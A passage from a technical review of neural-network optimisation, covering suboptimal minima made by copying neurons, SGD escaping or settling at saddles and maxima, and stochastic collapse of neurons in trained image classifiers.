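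With 21 neurons per hidden layer and 20 samples, the enlarged network is very wide, and it can represent the samples perfectly. Its minimum at 4.817 is therefore suboptimal and provides a counterexample to the conjecture.

Petzka and Sminchisescu then moved away from this point in 5,000 random directions, and none of them lowered the loss. They followed one of the directions of constant loss to a saddle and tried 5,000 random directions there. Most of these raised the loss, and the best one lowered it by only about 0.00003. Along the direction that the theory predicts, the loss fell by more than 0.1.

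The gap between these two numbers bears on the idea that noise lets training find its way out of the minimum. Near the saddle, a random displacement almost never points usefully downhill. Gradient descent does better than random probing, because the component of the displacement along the descending direction grows while the others shrink. It still has to reach the saddle first, and in the experiment Petzka and Sminchisescu moved the parameters there by hand. They report no training run from the minimum, with or without minibatch noise, so the experiment tests the shape of the loss but not whether noise allows escape.

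The two-neuron calculation gives a prediction for such a run. The equations for any pair of copies in the last hidden layer are the same as for two neurons, except that B has a weaker effect because each copy carries only a fraction of the outgoing weight.

For small learning rates, the noise should therefore pull the outgoing weights of every pair together, as it does in the small network. The run would drift towards equal shares, the point farthest from all the exits. A run that starts at a minimum built with very unequal shares is almost at an exit, so it might cross by chance before the noise evens out the shares.

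### A path from almost everywhere

Petzka and Sminchisescu also prove a positive result, Theorem 5, for very wide networks in which no layer after the wide one is wider than the layer before it. For any parameter setting and any ε > 0, there is another setting within distance ε from which a path leads to zero loss without the loss ever rising. It follows that every suboptimal local minimum in these networks belongs to a non-attracting region (Corollary 6).

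The proof has three steps:

1. Nguyen and Hein had shown that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters makes the columns of the wide layer's activation matrix linearly independent.
2. Once they are independent, adjusting only the weights that leave the wide layer can produce any continuous change in the inputs to the next layer.
3. Because the later layers never widen, the same freedom carries forward to the output.

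One can then move the predictions in a straight line from their current values z to the targets y. After a fraction t of the way, the loss is (1−t)²‖y−z‖², which falls to zero at t = 1.

The theorem does not bound how far the weights have to move. In the 2-21-21-1 network, the 21 neurons of the first hidden layer are identical, so their activation matrix has rank one. Perturbing their incoming weights by ε makes the columns only barely independent. With two inputs and no biases, the terms up to fourth order in the expansion of the activations in ε span at most 1+2+3+4+5 = 15 dimensions, fewer than the 20 samples. The remaining dimensions have to come from fifth-order terms, so some directions have a strength of only about ε⁵.

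The path in the proof uses the inverse of this matrix, so it generally needs weight changes of order 1/ε⁵, which is 100,000 for ε = 0.1. With biases the order is 1/ε³, or 1,000 for the same ε. As with the function (1−uv²)², nothing drives gradient descent along such a path.

Li and colleagues proved related results for a wider range of activation functions. They showed that a network has no suboptimal basins if its last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. By "basin" they mean a bounded set of minima with strictly higher loss all around it, not a basin of attraction. The result holds for any continuous activation function and any convex loss, provided that the inputs are nonzero and distinct. If the wide layer comes earlier, they need the later layers not to widen and their activations to be monotone.

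For a network with one input and any hidden layer narrower than the number of examples, Li and colleagues construct target values and an activation function that produce a suboptimal pit. For many smooth activation functions, a single neuron and three examples are enough to produce one.

The absence of pits is a weak guarantee, because width removes barriers but not suboptimal flat regions. Li and colleagues' own result on ReLU-like activations illustrates this. A one-hidden-layer network with these activations has no pits at any width, even with one neuron. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged, so the network's minima lie on unbounded sets and cannot form a bounded pit. Yet training a single ReLU neuron can easily get stuck at a bad fit.

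### Minima at infinity

Petzka and Sminchisescu also proved (Theorem 4) that, for almost every finite data set, any sigmoid network with at least two neurons in each hidden layer, however wide, has a local minimum at which some parameters are infinite. Training can approach this minimum but never reach it. The minimum is suboptimal whenever a constant prediction is not the best fit.

In the construction, the biases of all the neurons in the last hidden layer go to infinity, so each neuron outputs 1 on every example and the best the network can do is predict the mean of the targets. When the biases are large but finite, each neuron's output falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to e^(−b), where b is its bias, and the shortfall is larger on some examples than on others. Petzka and Sminchisescu show that the signs of the outgoing weights can be chosen so that each shortfall raises the loss.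 Gradient descent then increases the biases further.

This descent is very slow. If one neuron's excess loss is Ke^(−b) for a positive constant K, gradient flow gives db/dt = Ke^(−b), so the excess loss falls as 1/t and b grows only like the logarithm of t. Noise helps little, because every example's gradient with respect to b contains the same factor e^(−b), so the noise shrinks together with the average gradient. After n updates, the noise in each update has shrunk like 1/n, and the combined variance of the noise in all later updates is also of order 1/n. A run well into the saturated region therefore has little chance of getting back out, at least with a small learning rate.

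The conditions on signs and sizes are strict inequalities, which still hold if all the parameters change slightly, so the starting points that drift off to infinity should fill a positive volume. In a very wide network with non-widening later layers, Theorem 5 still guarantees a path from near each of these points to zero loss, along which the loss never rises.

The channels that Martinelli and colleagues described also lead to infinity, but through the outgoing weights of two neurons, which grow like 1/ε as the distance 2ε between their incoming weights shrinks. The pair computes a finite difference, which tends to a derivative as ε shrinks and adds a term (c·x)φ′(w·x) to the network in the limit. This term is a linear function of the input multiplied by an input-dependent gate, which two neurons cannot compute with finite weights.

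A run that leaves a constructed minimum may enter such a channel, as in the two-neuron network. Petzka and Sminchisescu followed the descending direction from their saddle only a short way, so their experiment does not show where that direction leads.

Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks from random starts, with up to 16 inputs, up to 16 neurons in a hidden layer and up to three hidden layers. Channels appeared in every data set, and in the networks with three hidden layers they appeared in every layer, sometimes in several at once. The loss along a channel approaches its limit like ε², while its slope with respect to the outgoing weights shrinks like ε³. The gradient flow solver never reached an end point, even though 1/ε got no higher than a few hundred.

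SGD and the related optimiser Adam stop much sooner because of their step size. The largest curvature of the loss, which is across the channel, grows like 1/ε². Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable once this curvature exceeds 2/η, so ε cannot fall much below √η. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 100 lets the two neurons get ten times closer.

In Martinelli and colleagues' example with two neurons and one input, the global optimum lies at the end of a channel, so a run that has stopped in a flat direction there has almost reached the best available fit. A run in Petzka and Sminchisescu's saturated region is instead approaching a constant prediction.

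### Does a random start avoid these minima?

Petzka and Sminchisescu remark that with proper initialisation "the chance of landing in this local minimum is vanishing". A random start has probability zero of falling exactly on any minimum, including a global one, so whether the remark holds depends on the size of the basin of attraction.

The basin around the constructed minima has positive volume. Petzka and Sminchisescu show in their proof that, at such a minimum, the loss has positive curvature in every direction except those along which it is exactly constant. Gradient flow that starts close enough to this region of constant loss therefore returns to it. These nearby starting points form an open set, so a random initialisation drawn from a continuous distribution that covers them lands in the basin with positive probability.

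A set with positive volume can still have a tiny probability. In the 2-21-21-1 network, all 21 neurons in each hidden layer would have to converge to the same incoming weights, and no experiment measures how often this happens. In small networks without biases, where only two neurons need to converge to the same weights, training from a random start often produces duplicated neurons. The remark is therefore plausible for a wide network full of copies, but wrong as a general rule about minima of measure zero.

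Petzka and Sminchisescu make a better argument for rarity, based on how often the construction works at all. Their example is extreme because it starts from a network with one neuron per layer. A less conspicuous minimum would start from a larger network, with only a few copied neurons. This starting network would need a local minimum with a high loss, and a neuron in each enlarged layer would have to satisfy the conditions on both B and D.

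These conditions quickly become hard to meet as the layers widen. If the previous and next layers have 100 neurons each, all 100 eigenvalues of B must have the same sign. D has 10,000 entries, and the zero gradient at the small network's minimum supplies only 100 equations for them, so the other 9,900 equations would have to hold by coincidence. When any condition fails, the copied point is a saddle. Petzka and Sminchisescu consider it conceivable, but do not claim to have proved, that high-loss local minima are "extremely rare" in large networks. Their argument counts only minima built by copying.

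Amari and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying the dynamics of two hidden neurons that feed several outputs. In a deep network, the neurons of the next layer act as these outputs. If the two hidden neurons have the same incoming weights, the total outgoing weight to each output can be split between them in any way, and differently for each output, without changing the function the network computes. The loss is therefore constant over a set with as many dimensions as there are outputs.

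The gradient on the first neuron's incoming weights is a sum of the D_s, weighted by its outgoing weights. This gradient vanishes for every division when there is one output, but only for special divisions when there are several. If the D_s satisfy just one linear relation, as Amari and colleagues assume, the special divisions form the λ-line. Everywhere else on the set, the average gradient separates the two neurons at a finite speed, even without noise. On the λ-line, every point is a saddle because D is nonzero. Amari and colleagues infer that large networks escape the serious slowdowns that these sets cause in small ones.

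Amari and colleagues note an exception to their argument. If the outputs' weight vectors all point in the same direction, the outputs are in effect one output, and the attracting part can return. Petzka and Sminchisescu's deep example falls under this exception, since the 21 neurons of its second hidden layer are copies of one another. The argument also assumes that the average incoming weights and the total outgoing weights have already settled at their best one-neuron values, although Amari and colleagues admit that these need not settle faster than the rest.

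So in large networks the protection comes mainly from the neurons downstream, which remove the attracting region whatever the starting point, and not from the width of the layer. According to Amari and colleagues, a network with one output and many hidden neurons behaves as badly as one with two hidden neurons, because D is always zero in its last hidden layer. Only the condition on B can prevent a suboptimal minimum there. An image classifier with ten outputs also has the protection in its last hidden layer, unless the outputs are redundant.

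Where the conditions fail, the resulting saddle can still delay training. Petzka and Sminchisescu note that such a saddle can resemble a local minimum, in that most small changes to the parameters raise the loss. How long a run stays there depends on how strongly the loss curves downwards in the few directions that lead out.

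## Test landscapes where SGD settles on a maximum or in a flat valley

Copying a neuron produces a saddle when the conditions for a minimum fail. The argument that noise helps SGD escape is strongest at saddles, because the loss already decreases in some direction. Noise only has to move the parameters slightly in that direction, and the average gradient then carries them further. Several theorems make this precise, but they all assume that the noise acts along the escape directions, which minibatch noise fails to do in some very simple landscapes.

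### Theorems that keep SGD off saddles

*Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations* (Pemantle, 1990) considers a particle whose nth step has a size of order 1/n and on average follows a fixed vector field. The particle cannot converge to an unstable critical point of the field if the noise is "sufficiently omnidirectional". The parameters in SGD move this way when the learning rate shrinks like 1/n, with −∇L as the field.

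In *Escaping From Saddle Points*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) added a bound on the number of updates. They call a saddle strict if the curvature is negative in at least one direction. If that curvature is −c, a displacement in that direction grows like e^(ct), so it takes a time of only about 7/c to grow from 0.001 to 1. Their method adds a random vector of length 1 to every stochastic gradient. If all saddles are strict and all minima are bowl-shaped, it gets close to a local minimum within roughly 1/η² updates, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The extra vector is unnecessary if the minibatch noise already has appreciable variance in every direction.

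The bound of Ge and colleagues grows steeply with the number of parameters d. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) reduced this dependence to a factor of log⁴ d for full-batch gradient descent with occasional random jumps. The points from which gradient descent gets stuck at a saddle form a thin band, and a random jump rarely lands in it. Without the jumps, gradient descent can need exponentially many steps to escape, according to *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017).

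Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues proved the most general version in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020). They showed that SGD has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle or a connected set of them, such as a ridge. This holds for any starting point and for learning rates that shrink like 1/n^p, with p at most 1. The noise Z must keep the average of max(0, Z·u) above some constant c > 0 for every unit vector u and at every parameter setting.

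Mertikopoulos and colleagues remark that a generic loss with at least as many examples as parameters satisfies this condition. Neural networks are not generic in this sense, because at points on a symmetry's mirror, the noise perpendicular to the mirror is exactly zero.

*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) describes a result by Daneshmand and co-authors that bounds the number of updates by a quantity proportional to 1/γ⁴, where γ is the smallest variance of the noise along the escaping direction at any saddle. Halving γ multiplies the bound by 16, and at γ = 0 there is no bound.

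None of these theorems shows that a run will leave a non-attracting region. Ge and colleagues exclude flat minima by assumption. The 2017 algorithm of Jin and colleagues stops and returns its current point if the loss has not dropped enough some time after a jump, so it would return a flat suboptimal minimum. Mertikopoulos and colleagues require every point of the connected critical set to be a strict saddle, but the line in the two-neuron network also contains minima.

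Even at the exit from such a region, escape is slower than the theorems suggest. In the example x²(1−y²), all the curvatures are zero at the exit (0, 1). A run displaced by ε in a descending direction takes time of order 1/ε to get away, compared with log(1/ε) at a strict saddle. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses degenerate saddles of this kind to explain why training can be very slow even on a landscape without bad minima.

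Shrinking steps can also stop a run at a degenerate point where the noise has full strength. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* (1991) treats a one-dimensional process with steps of order 1/n and a point p where the drift is zero, with upward drift on both sides. Suppose the drift below p is k times the distance to p. The process can converge to p if k is below ½, but not if k is above ½. The distance shrinks like n^(−k), while all the noise still to come adds up to about n^(−1/2), so when k is below ½ the remaining noise is too weak to carry the process past p.

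### A maximum that attracts SGD

*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a model with one parameter θ whose loss on each example is ½xθ², so the gradient noise vanishes at the critical point θ = 0. If x is 1 for half of the examples and −1.1 for the other half, the average loss is −0.025θ², which has a maximum at 0. Full-batch gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 + 0.05η at every update, so it moves away from the maximum at any learning rate.

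SGD with one example per update multiplies θ by 1 − ηx, which is 1 − η or 1 + 1.1η, equally often. One update of each kind gives a combined factor of

(1 − η)(1 + 1.1η) = 1 + 0.1η − 1.1η².

This factor is greater than 1 if η is below 1/11, so θ grows and SGD leaves the maximum. Above 1/11 the factor is less than 1 and SGD converges to the maximum. At η ≈ 1.39 the factor reaches −1, and beyond that the steps are so large that |θ| grows again, as it would at a minimum.

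With η = 0.5, the two factors are 0.5 and 1.55, and their product is 0.775. After 100 updates, θ in a typical run is about three millionths of its starting value. Yet the average of θ over many runs grows by 2.5% per update, to about 12 times its starting value. The average grows because roughly 1% of the runs draw so many examples with x = −1.1 that θ ends up larger than it began, sometimes enormously.

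We can tell which of the two describes an actual run by taking the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. After t updates, log|θ| has changed by the sum of t independent draws of log|1 − ηx|. This sum is close to μt, where μ is the mean of log|1 − ηx|, and its random spread grows only like √t. If μ is negative, the probability that θ is farther than any fixed distance from 0 tends to zero, even while the mean of θ grows without limit. In the example, μ is half the logarithm of |(1 − η)(1 + 1.1η)|, so it changes sign at η = 1/11.

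For small η, μ is approximately −ηE[x] − ½η²E[x²], where E denotes the average over examples. The first term is the outward push of the average gradient, and the second is the contraction from multiplicative noise, as in geometric Brownian motion. SGD therefore stays at the maximum if η exceeds about −2E[x]/E[x²]. Larger batches weaken the contraction, so with batches of two the threshold in the example rises from 0.091 to about 0.18.

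Below the threshold, SGD escapes, but slowly. Escape is fastest at a learning rate of about 0.045, where θ grows by a factor of e in about 880 updates. If the second value of x is −1.01 instead of −1.1, the same growth takes about 81,000 updates even at the best learning rate. Ziyin and colleagues prove that escape can take arbitrarily long even if the learning rate is tuned to the best value up to 1.

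Lowering the learning rate later in training may not rescue a run in which θ has shrunk towards zero. In 1,000 updates at η = 0.5, θ typically shrinks by a factor of e^127, and reversing this would take about 112,000 updates at the best learning rate. In 32-bit arithmetic the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so θ would round to exactly zero before the 1,000 updates ended and stay there.

Ziyin and colleagues confirmed the effect in simulations. They did 2,000 runs with x equal to 1 or −2 and η = 0.8, and the runs gathered at the maximum. They then added ¼θ⁴ to the loss, which creates two minima at θ ≈ ±0.71. The runs still gathered at the maximum, although many had started close to a minimum. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, also converged to the maximum in the example with x = 1 or −1.1, with or without momentum. Adam converged to it only without momentum.

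The theorem of Ge and colleagues does not apply here because the noise disappears at the maximum and grows without bound far away from it, so that one unlucky batch can bring a distant run back. Adding a little constant noise would keep θ from settling exactly at 0, but farther out the multiplicative noise would still dominate and pull most runs back.

Ziyin and colleagues also trained one neuron with a squaring activation, incoming weight w and outgoing weight v. For an input of 1, it outputs m = vw². The label is −1 or 2, equally often. The average squared error is m² − m + 2.5, which has a minimum of 2.25 at m = ½. On the line w = 0, the error is 2.5 and every example's gradient is zero. Points on this line with v > 0 are saddles. Those with v < 0 are suboptimal local minima, so they form a non-attracting region with its exit at v = 0.

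In 1,000 runs, w started between −1 and 1 and v between 0 and 1. With η = 0.001, all the runs reached the valley of best solutions. With η = 0.1, all of them settled at the exit, w = v = 0, where the noise is zero.

A negative starting value of v can be a problem even without noise. Gradient flow keeps w² − 2v² constant, so a run that starts with v < 0 and w² < 2v² ends on the flat set of minima. If both weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, this happens in about 32% of runs.

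### Saddles where the noise vanishes

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, apply the same reasoning to networks. At what they call a Type-I saddle, gradients differ between examples, and the resulting noise pushes SGD away. At a Type-II saddle, every example's gradient is zero in every direction where the average loss is flat or curves downwards. Noise may remain in the other directions, but it does not help SGD escape.

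The two-neuron network has saddles of both types. If the segment |z| < 1 consists of minima, the saddles beyond its ends are Type-I, so a run that passes either end has the noise it needs to escape them. If the segment consists of saddles, its midpoint is Type-II because the two neurons are identical there.

Near a Type-II saddle, each update multiplies the displacement from the saddle by a random matrix I − ηĤ, where Ĥ is the curvature matrix of the batch's loss. The saddle is probabilistically stable if SGD converges to it in probability, meaning that the chance of being farther from it than any fixed distance tends to zero. If all the batch matrices act along one direction, with curvature h, this happens exactly when the mean of log|1 − ηh| is negative. With several directions, this mean is replaced by the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run growth rate of the logarithm of the distance. The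 linearised run converges from every start exactly when this exponent is negative.

Under the usual stability criterion, a point is stable if the average distance from it, or the average of some higher power of that distance, tends to zero. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, by this criterion, a saddle is unstable from almost every start, so an analysis based on averages cannot detect SGD converging to a saddle. A saddle attracts SGD only if the noise is strong relative to the downward curvature. With a small enough learning rate, the sign of the exponent depends only on the average curvature, and SGD leaves any strict saddle.

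A second single-neuron experiment compares the two criteria, using swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, as the activation and 100 training labels that were mostly noise. The loss had a sharp minimum with curvature 7.7, a flatter one with curvature 3.0, and a saddle where both weights are zero. Under the mean-square stability criterion, a run started in the sharp minimum should move to the flatter one as the learning rate rises. Instead, runs started in either minimum moved to the saddle and, at still higher learning rates, diverged.

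According to Ziyin and colleagues, almost all ordinary initialisations are close to a Type-II saddle. They prove that, for activations that pass through the origin, the point where a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero is a Type-II saddle whenever it is not a minimum. The gradient on these weights is zero there for every example, because the gradient on the incoming weights has the outgoing weights as a factor, the gradient on the outgoing weights has the neuron's output as a factor, and both factors are zero. Random initialisation draws weights around zero, so a run starts near this point.

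The 1/11 example also applies near this saddle. For a neuron with weights v and w, one input x, label y and an activation of slope 1 at zero, the loss near zero is approximately a constant minus xy·vw. Each update then multiplies v + w by 1 + ηxy and v − w by 1 − ηxy. Suppose xy is 1.1 or −1, equally often, which leaves a weak correlation to learn. The factors for v + w are then 1 + 1.1η and 1 − η. For η between 1/11 and about 1.3, the sum and the difference both shrink over many updates, so the neuron's weights go to zero.

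In a wide network, small weights do not guarantee that the approximation around zero holds. If a layer has n neurons with weights of size about 1/√n, the layer's output is not small, and the approximation can fail from the first update. The theorem identifies the saddle but not how far a standard initialisation is from it. The effect does occur in full networks, including image classifiers. In deep networks, escape from the origin is a separate difficulty.

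### Two valleys, one of them sticky

A flat valley of minima has no descending direction nearby, so a run can leave only by moving along the valley. Minibatch noise does not act along the valley if the network computes the same function everywhere on it, as on the lines created by copying a neuron. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) makes the more general argument that noise near a minimum aligns with the curvature of the loss, which leaves SGD "frozen along the flat directions".

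Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, tested motion along valleys in landscapes with one or two parameters. Their work was motivated by singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models with degenerate minima. The theory assigns each minimum a learning coefficient k, such that the volume of nearby parameters with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^k. For example, k is ½ for the loss x² and ¼ for x⁴. Among minima of equal loss, a Bayesian learner with enough data concentrates on the one with the smallest k, which is the most degenerate. Corlouer and Macé asked whether SGD ends up there too.

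Their models predict Q times the input, where Q is a polynomial in the parameters. The inputs and targets are independent random numbers, so the best value of Q is zero, and the average loss is Q² apart from constants. They used a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20.

In one landscape the loss is (x² + y²)²x², which is zero all along the line x = 0. The origin is the most degenerate point on this line and the only point where the curvature across the line is zero. Corlouer and Macé followed 1,000 runs for 5,000 updates, and the runs moved along the line towards the origin, ever more slowly. On the line, single examples push x back and forth but not y. Once x is nonzero, the average loss slopes down towards the origin.

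The drift speed can be calculated much as for the two-neuron network. The noise in x is proportional to y², and the restoring curvature is proportional to y⁴, so x fluctuates with variance η/(2β) whatever the value of y. The resulting drift reduces y by (η²/β)y³ per update. With the paper's learning rate and batch size, and without momentum, a run needs about 300,000 updates to get from y = 1 to y = 0.5. Random motion in y over the same period is only a few hundredths, so the run moves toward the origin mainly through the steady drift that noise across the valley produces, not by wandering along the valley.

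Another landscape has the loss (x² + y²)²x⁴. The line x = 0 still has zero loss, but now the gradient of Q is zero there, and so is every example's gradient. Runs approached the line and stopped, and their distance from the origin stayed constant, although no barrier separates them from it. The line is an invariant set, like the one in the landscape where each example's loss is a multiple of x²(1−y²).

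The drift in the landscape where runs kept moving does not clearly support the escape claim. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (2022) also describes a two-dimensional valley in which noise aligned with the curvature drives SGD towards flatter points. Such a drift would lead to an exit from a non-attracting region, because the curvature across the valley falls to zero there. In the two-neuron network, however, the drift leads to the midpoint of the segment, where the noise across the line is weakest but the curvature is greatest. In Corlouer and Macé's valley, the flattest point is also the point with the weakest noise, so their experiment cannot separate the two influences.

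Corlouer and Macé's one-parameter landscapes do have a barrier between two minima. With the loss (x + 1.8)²(x − 1.8)⁴, nearly all of 10,000 runs had left the sharp minimum at −1.8 for the degenerate one at 1.8 after 500 updates. Much of this is due to the learning rate. Gradient descent with η = 0.01 becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds 200. By their definition of the loss, the curvature at the sharp minimum is 168 on average and exceeds 200 on about a quarter of the batches. They found that sharpness and learning rate affected the escape rate more than the barrier's height did. When both minima were degenerate, no run crossed the barrier.

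All the minima in these landscapes are global ones, so the experiments say nothing about how often SGD gets stuck at a bad fit.

### Late training as diffusion in a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, study movement along flat regions in trained networks. In an ordinary random walk, distance from the start grows like √t with time t. A particle in porous rock keeps entering dead ends, so its distance grows more slowly, like t^α with α below ½. The paper models late training as this slower movement and sets α = s/(2k), where k is the learning coefficient and s is the spectral dimension. The volume of parameters the run visits grows like t^(s/2).

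They argue that s cannot exceed k in the long run, so α is at most ½. A small k means a large volume of good parameters, which slows a run. To measure the exponents, they continued training language models that had already converged, and fine-tuned image models with an adaptive optimiser followed by SGD at a low learning rate. The last column of the table, derived from the exponents, gives how many times longer a run must last to get twice as far.

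| Model | Learning coefficient k | Exponent α | Factor in time to double the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random walk | – | 0.5 | 4 |
| TinyStories-33M (language) | 39.3 | 0.49 | 4 |
| TinyStories-1M (language) | 32 | 0.33 | 8 |
| TinyLlama-15M (language) | 76.1 | 0.32 | 9 |
| ResNet18 (images) | 72.05 | 0.004 | about 10⁷⁵ |
| VGG16 (images) | 159.7 | 0.001 | about 10³⁰⁰ |

If these exponents persist, the image models have effectively stopped and will not reach any exit they have not already reached. The language models still move, but mostly more slowly than a random walk. In those cases, an escape time calculated for a random walk is too short, and the error grows with the distance to the exit.

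The measurements are better evidence that the networks move slowly than they are for the explanation of why. Hennick and De Baerdemacker obtain s by fitting α to the observed distances and multiplying by 2k. The inequality s ≤ k then holds whenever α is at most ½, so confirming it in the image and language models only restates the observation that they move no faster than a random walk. A separate comparison gives stronger evidence: across many networks trained on handwritten digits, the distance travelled correlated strongly with the average learning coefficient.

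The theory also predicts where runs end. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks on a toy classification task and compared their final parameters with approximate samples from the Bayesian posterior. SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more than the posterior did. After they reweighted the SGD distribution to account for how accessible each region is, the two distributions nearly agreed. However, they chose one scale in the reweighting to make the theory fit, and the theory assumes large batches and a steady state. Even so, the mismatch before reweighting would be expected if SGD cannot reach every region of good parameters from a given start.

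In one of their formulas, the time to pass through a small flat region is proportional to its volume of low-loss parameters, divided by the strength of the diffusion and by the "capacitance" of the exit, a measure of how easily a diffusing particle hits it. For flat sets made by copying neurons, the obstacle is the diffusion strength, because noise along such a set is zero. The capacitance should not be an obstacle, because these sets have large exits. Exit-time theory often excludes the case of zero noise. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026), for instance, treats degenerate wells under noise of constant strength.

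Other flat directions do carry noise. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) tracked SGD in an image network and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The runs spread steadily in directions with curvature near zero or slightly below, but stayed confined in sharply curved directions. The curvature of the average loss can be near zero because the examples' contributions cancel, even though the network's function changes along that direction. Single examples can still push the run along the valley floor in that case, so it could reach an exit by a random walk. They cannot push it along the floor if the valley is flat because the network's function does not change.

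## Vanishing and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks

In small models, training can settle at a point where a neuron has zero weights or two neurons are identical. Chen and colleagues looked for the same outcome in image classifiers trained from ordinary random initialisations. They call it stochastic collapse when minibatch noise draws training towards an invariant set, which SGD cannot leave once it enters, so the network ends up behaving like a smaller one.

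If the activation function passes through the origin, a fully connected network with h hidden layers of k neurons has hk sets of parameter values in which one neuron's weights and bias are all zero, and hk(k−1)/2 in which two neurons have identical weights and biases. Ten hidden layers of 512 neurons give 5,120 vanishing-neuron sets and about 1.3 million identical-pair sets. Residual connections, which add a layer's output to that of a later layer, make the conditions stricter, because a neuron's weights must vanish or match in both connected layers.

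### When noise attracts

Consider one direction leading away from an invariant set, and let θ be the distance along it. Chen and colleagues replace SGD with a continuous random process,

dθ = −L′(θ) dt + √(2D(θ)) dB,

where dB is a random increment with variance dt. The noise strength D(θ) is η/(2β) times the variance of the single-example gradients at θ, so it grows with the ratio of learning rate to batch size. On the set, every example's gradient along θ is zero, so L′(0) and D(0) are zero. Since D cannot be negative, it has a minimum there and D′(0) is zero too. Close to the set, this leaves geometric Brownian motion:

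dθ ≈ −L″(0)θ dt + √(D″(0)) θ dB.

Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, then gives

d log θ = −(L″(0) + ½D″(0)) dt + √(D″(0)) dB.

As in the discrete case, the drift determines the long-run outcome, so θ shrinks towards zero if L″(0) + ½D″(0) is positive and moves away if it is negative. The noise term ½D″(0) is never negative, so strong enough noise can keep training at a saddle.

For example, suppose L″(0) = −0.01 and the curvatures of the individual examples' losses have a standard deviation of 3. Then ½D″(0) = 9η/(2β). With η = 0.1, this is 0.014 for batches of 32, so the set attracts, and 0.007 for batches of 64, so the set repels.

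In the attracting case, the median distance from the set shrinks by a factor of e about every 2,500 updates, so after 40,000 updates it is roughly a ten-millionth of its starting value. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, the set starts to repel, but the median run needs about 189,000 updates to return to its starting distance.

Chen and colleagues tested the condition on the loss ¼(θ² − 1.5)², which has a maximum at 0 and minima at about ±1.22, with noise of size ζ|θ|. Under the condition, the threshold is ζ = √3 (about 1.73). They simulated 10,000 runs at each of 50 noise levels, and the share that ended at the maximum jumped near this value. Weaker noise also shifts the runs toward 0. According to their formula for the long-run distribution, the most likely position at ζ = 1 is 0.71 instead of 1.22.

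Under Ramachandran and Sra's trapping condition, noise alone cannot trap a run if it is equally strong in several directions off the set. With k such directions, its contribution changes from ½D″ to (1 − k/2)D″. Two filters in the widest layers of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, can differ in 9,217 weights and biases, so the condition can hold there only if the noise is concentrated in a few directions or something else pulls the run inward. The high-dimensional version of the theorem gives a sufficient condition, so collapse could still occur if the condition failed.

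### How closely the continuous process follows SGD

The continuous process matches the mean and variance of each SGD update and is accurate for small learning rates. In the earlier example where SGD settles on a maximum, the condition gives a threshold learning rate of 0.0907, compared with the exact value of 1/11 (0.0909). At η = 0.5, log|θ| falls by 0.113 per update in the continuous process and by 0.127 in SGD. Above a learning rate of about 1.39, SGD moves away from the maximum again, but the continuous process still predicts attraction that strengthens as the learning rate increases.

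Chen and colleagues saw such an upper limit in a network with two hidden neurons trained with random label noise. The neurons became identical faster as the learning rate or the noise increased, up to a threshold beyond which collapse stopped. Ganguli (2023) explained in the lecture *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)* that the group's theorems concern the continuous process and that the group tested its predictions on SGD.

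### The image classifiers

Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (small images in 10 classes) and ResNet-18, a network with residual connections, on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). They replaced ReLU with the smooth activation GELU because ReLU has extra symmetries that might create larger invariant sets. They used SGD with momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and standard data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images.

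The difference between two neurons' weight vectors w and w′ was measured by 2‖w − w′‖²/(‖w‖² + ‖w′‖²), which is 0 for identical vectors and about 2 for unrelated ones. A neuron counted as vanished if the norms of its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in its layer. The remaining neurons were grouped into clusters of near-duplicates, and the number of clusters was taken as the number of independent neurons.

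They describe the threshold for a match in two ways, as a normalised distance below 0.1 and as a difference below 10% of the weights' norm. For vectors of equal length, the first version allows a difference of up to 32% of the norm. Even at that limit, the cosine similarity would be 0.95, which is very unlikely to arise by chance between vectors of thousands of weights.

Large clusters formed in both networks, most clearly in a VGG-16 trained for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and a ResNet-18 trained for a million steps at 0.02. Neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as they must near an identical-pair set. In layers that collapsed strongly, the pairwise distances between neurons developed a peak near 0 during training, while in other layers they stayed near 2.

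In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. According to Ganguli, the layers before this expansion did not collapse. In ResNet-18, the share rose and fell from layer to layer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the residual connections. They plot the shares by layer but give no overall percentage, and they count vanished and merged neurons together.

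Chen and colleagues also varied the training conditions:

- **Learning rate.** After 100,000 steps, networks trained at higher learning rates typically had fewer independent neurons.
- **Label noise.** Randomly replacing some labels with wrong ones, drawn afresh for every batch, also reduced the number over a million steps.
- **Batch size.** At a fixed learning rate of 0.02, changing the batch size moved the number in no consistent direction. The theory predicts that halving the batch size has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Chen and colleagues suspect that sampling without replacement and the randomness of data augmentation explain the mismatch.

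### Noise or weight decay?

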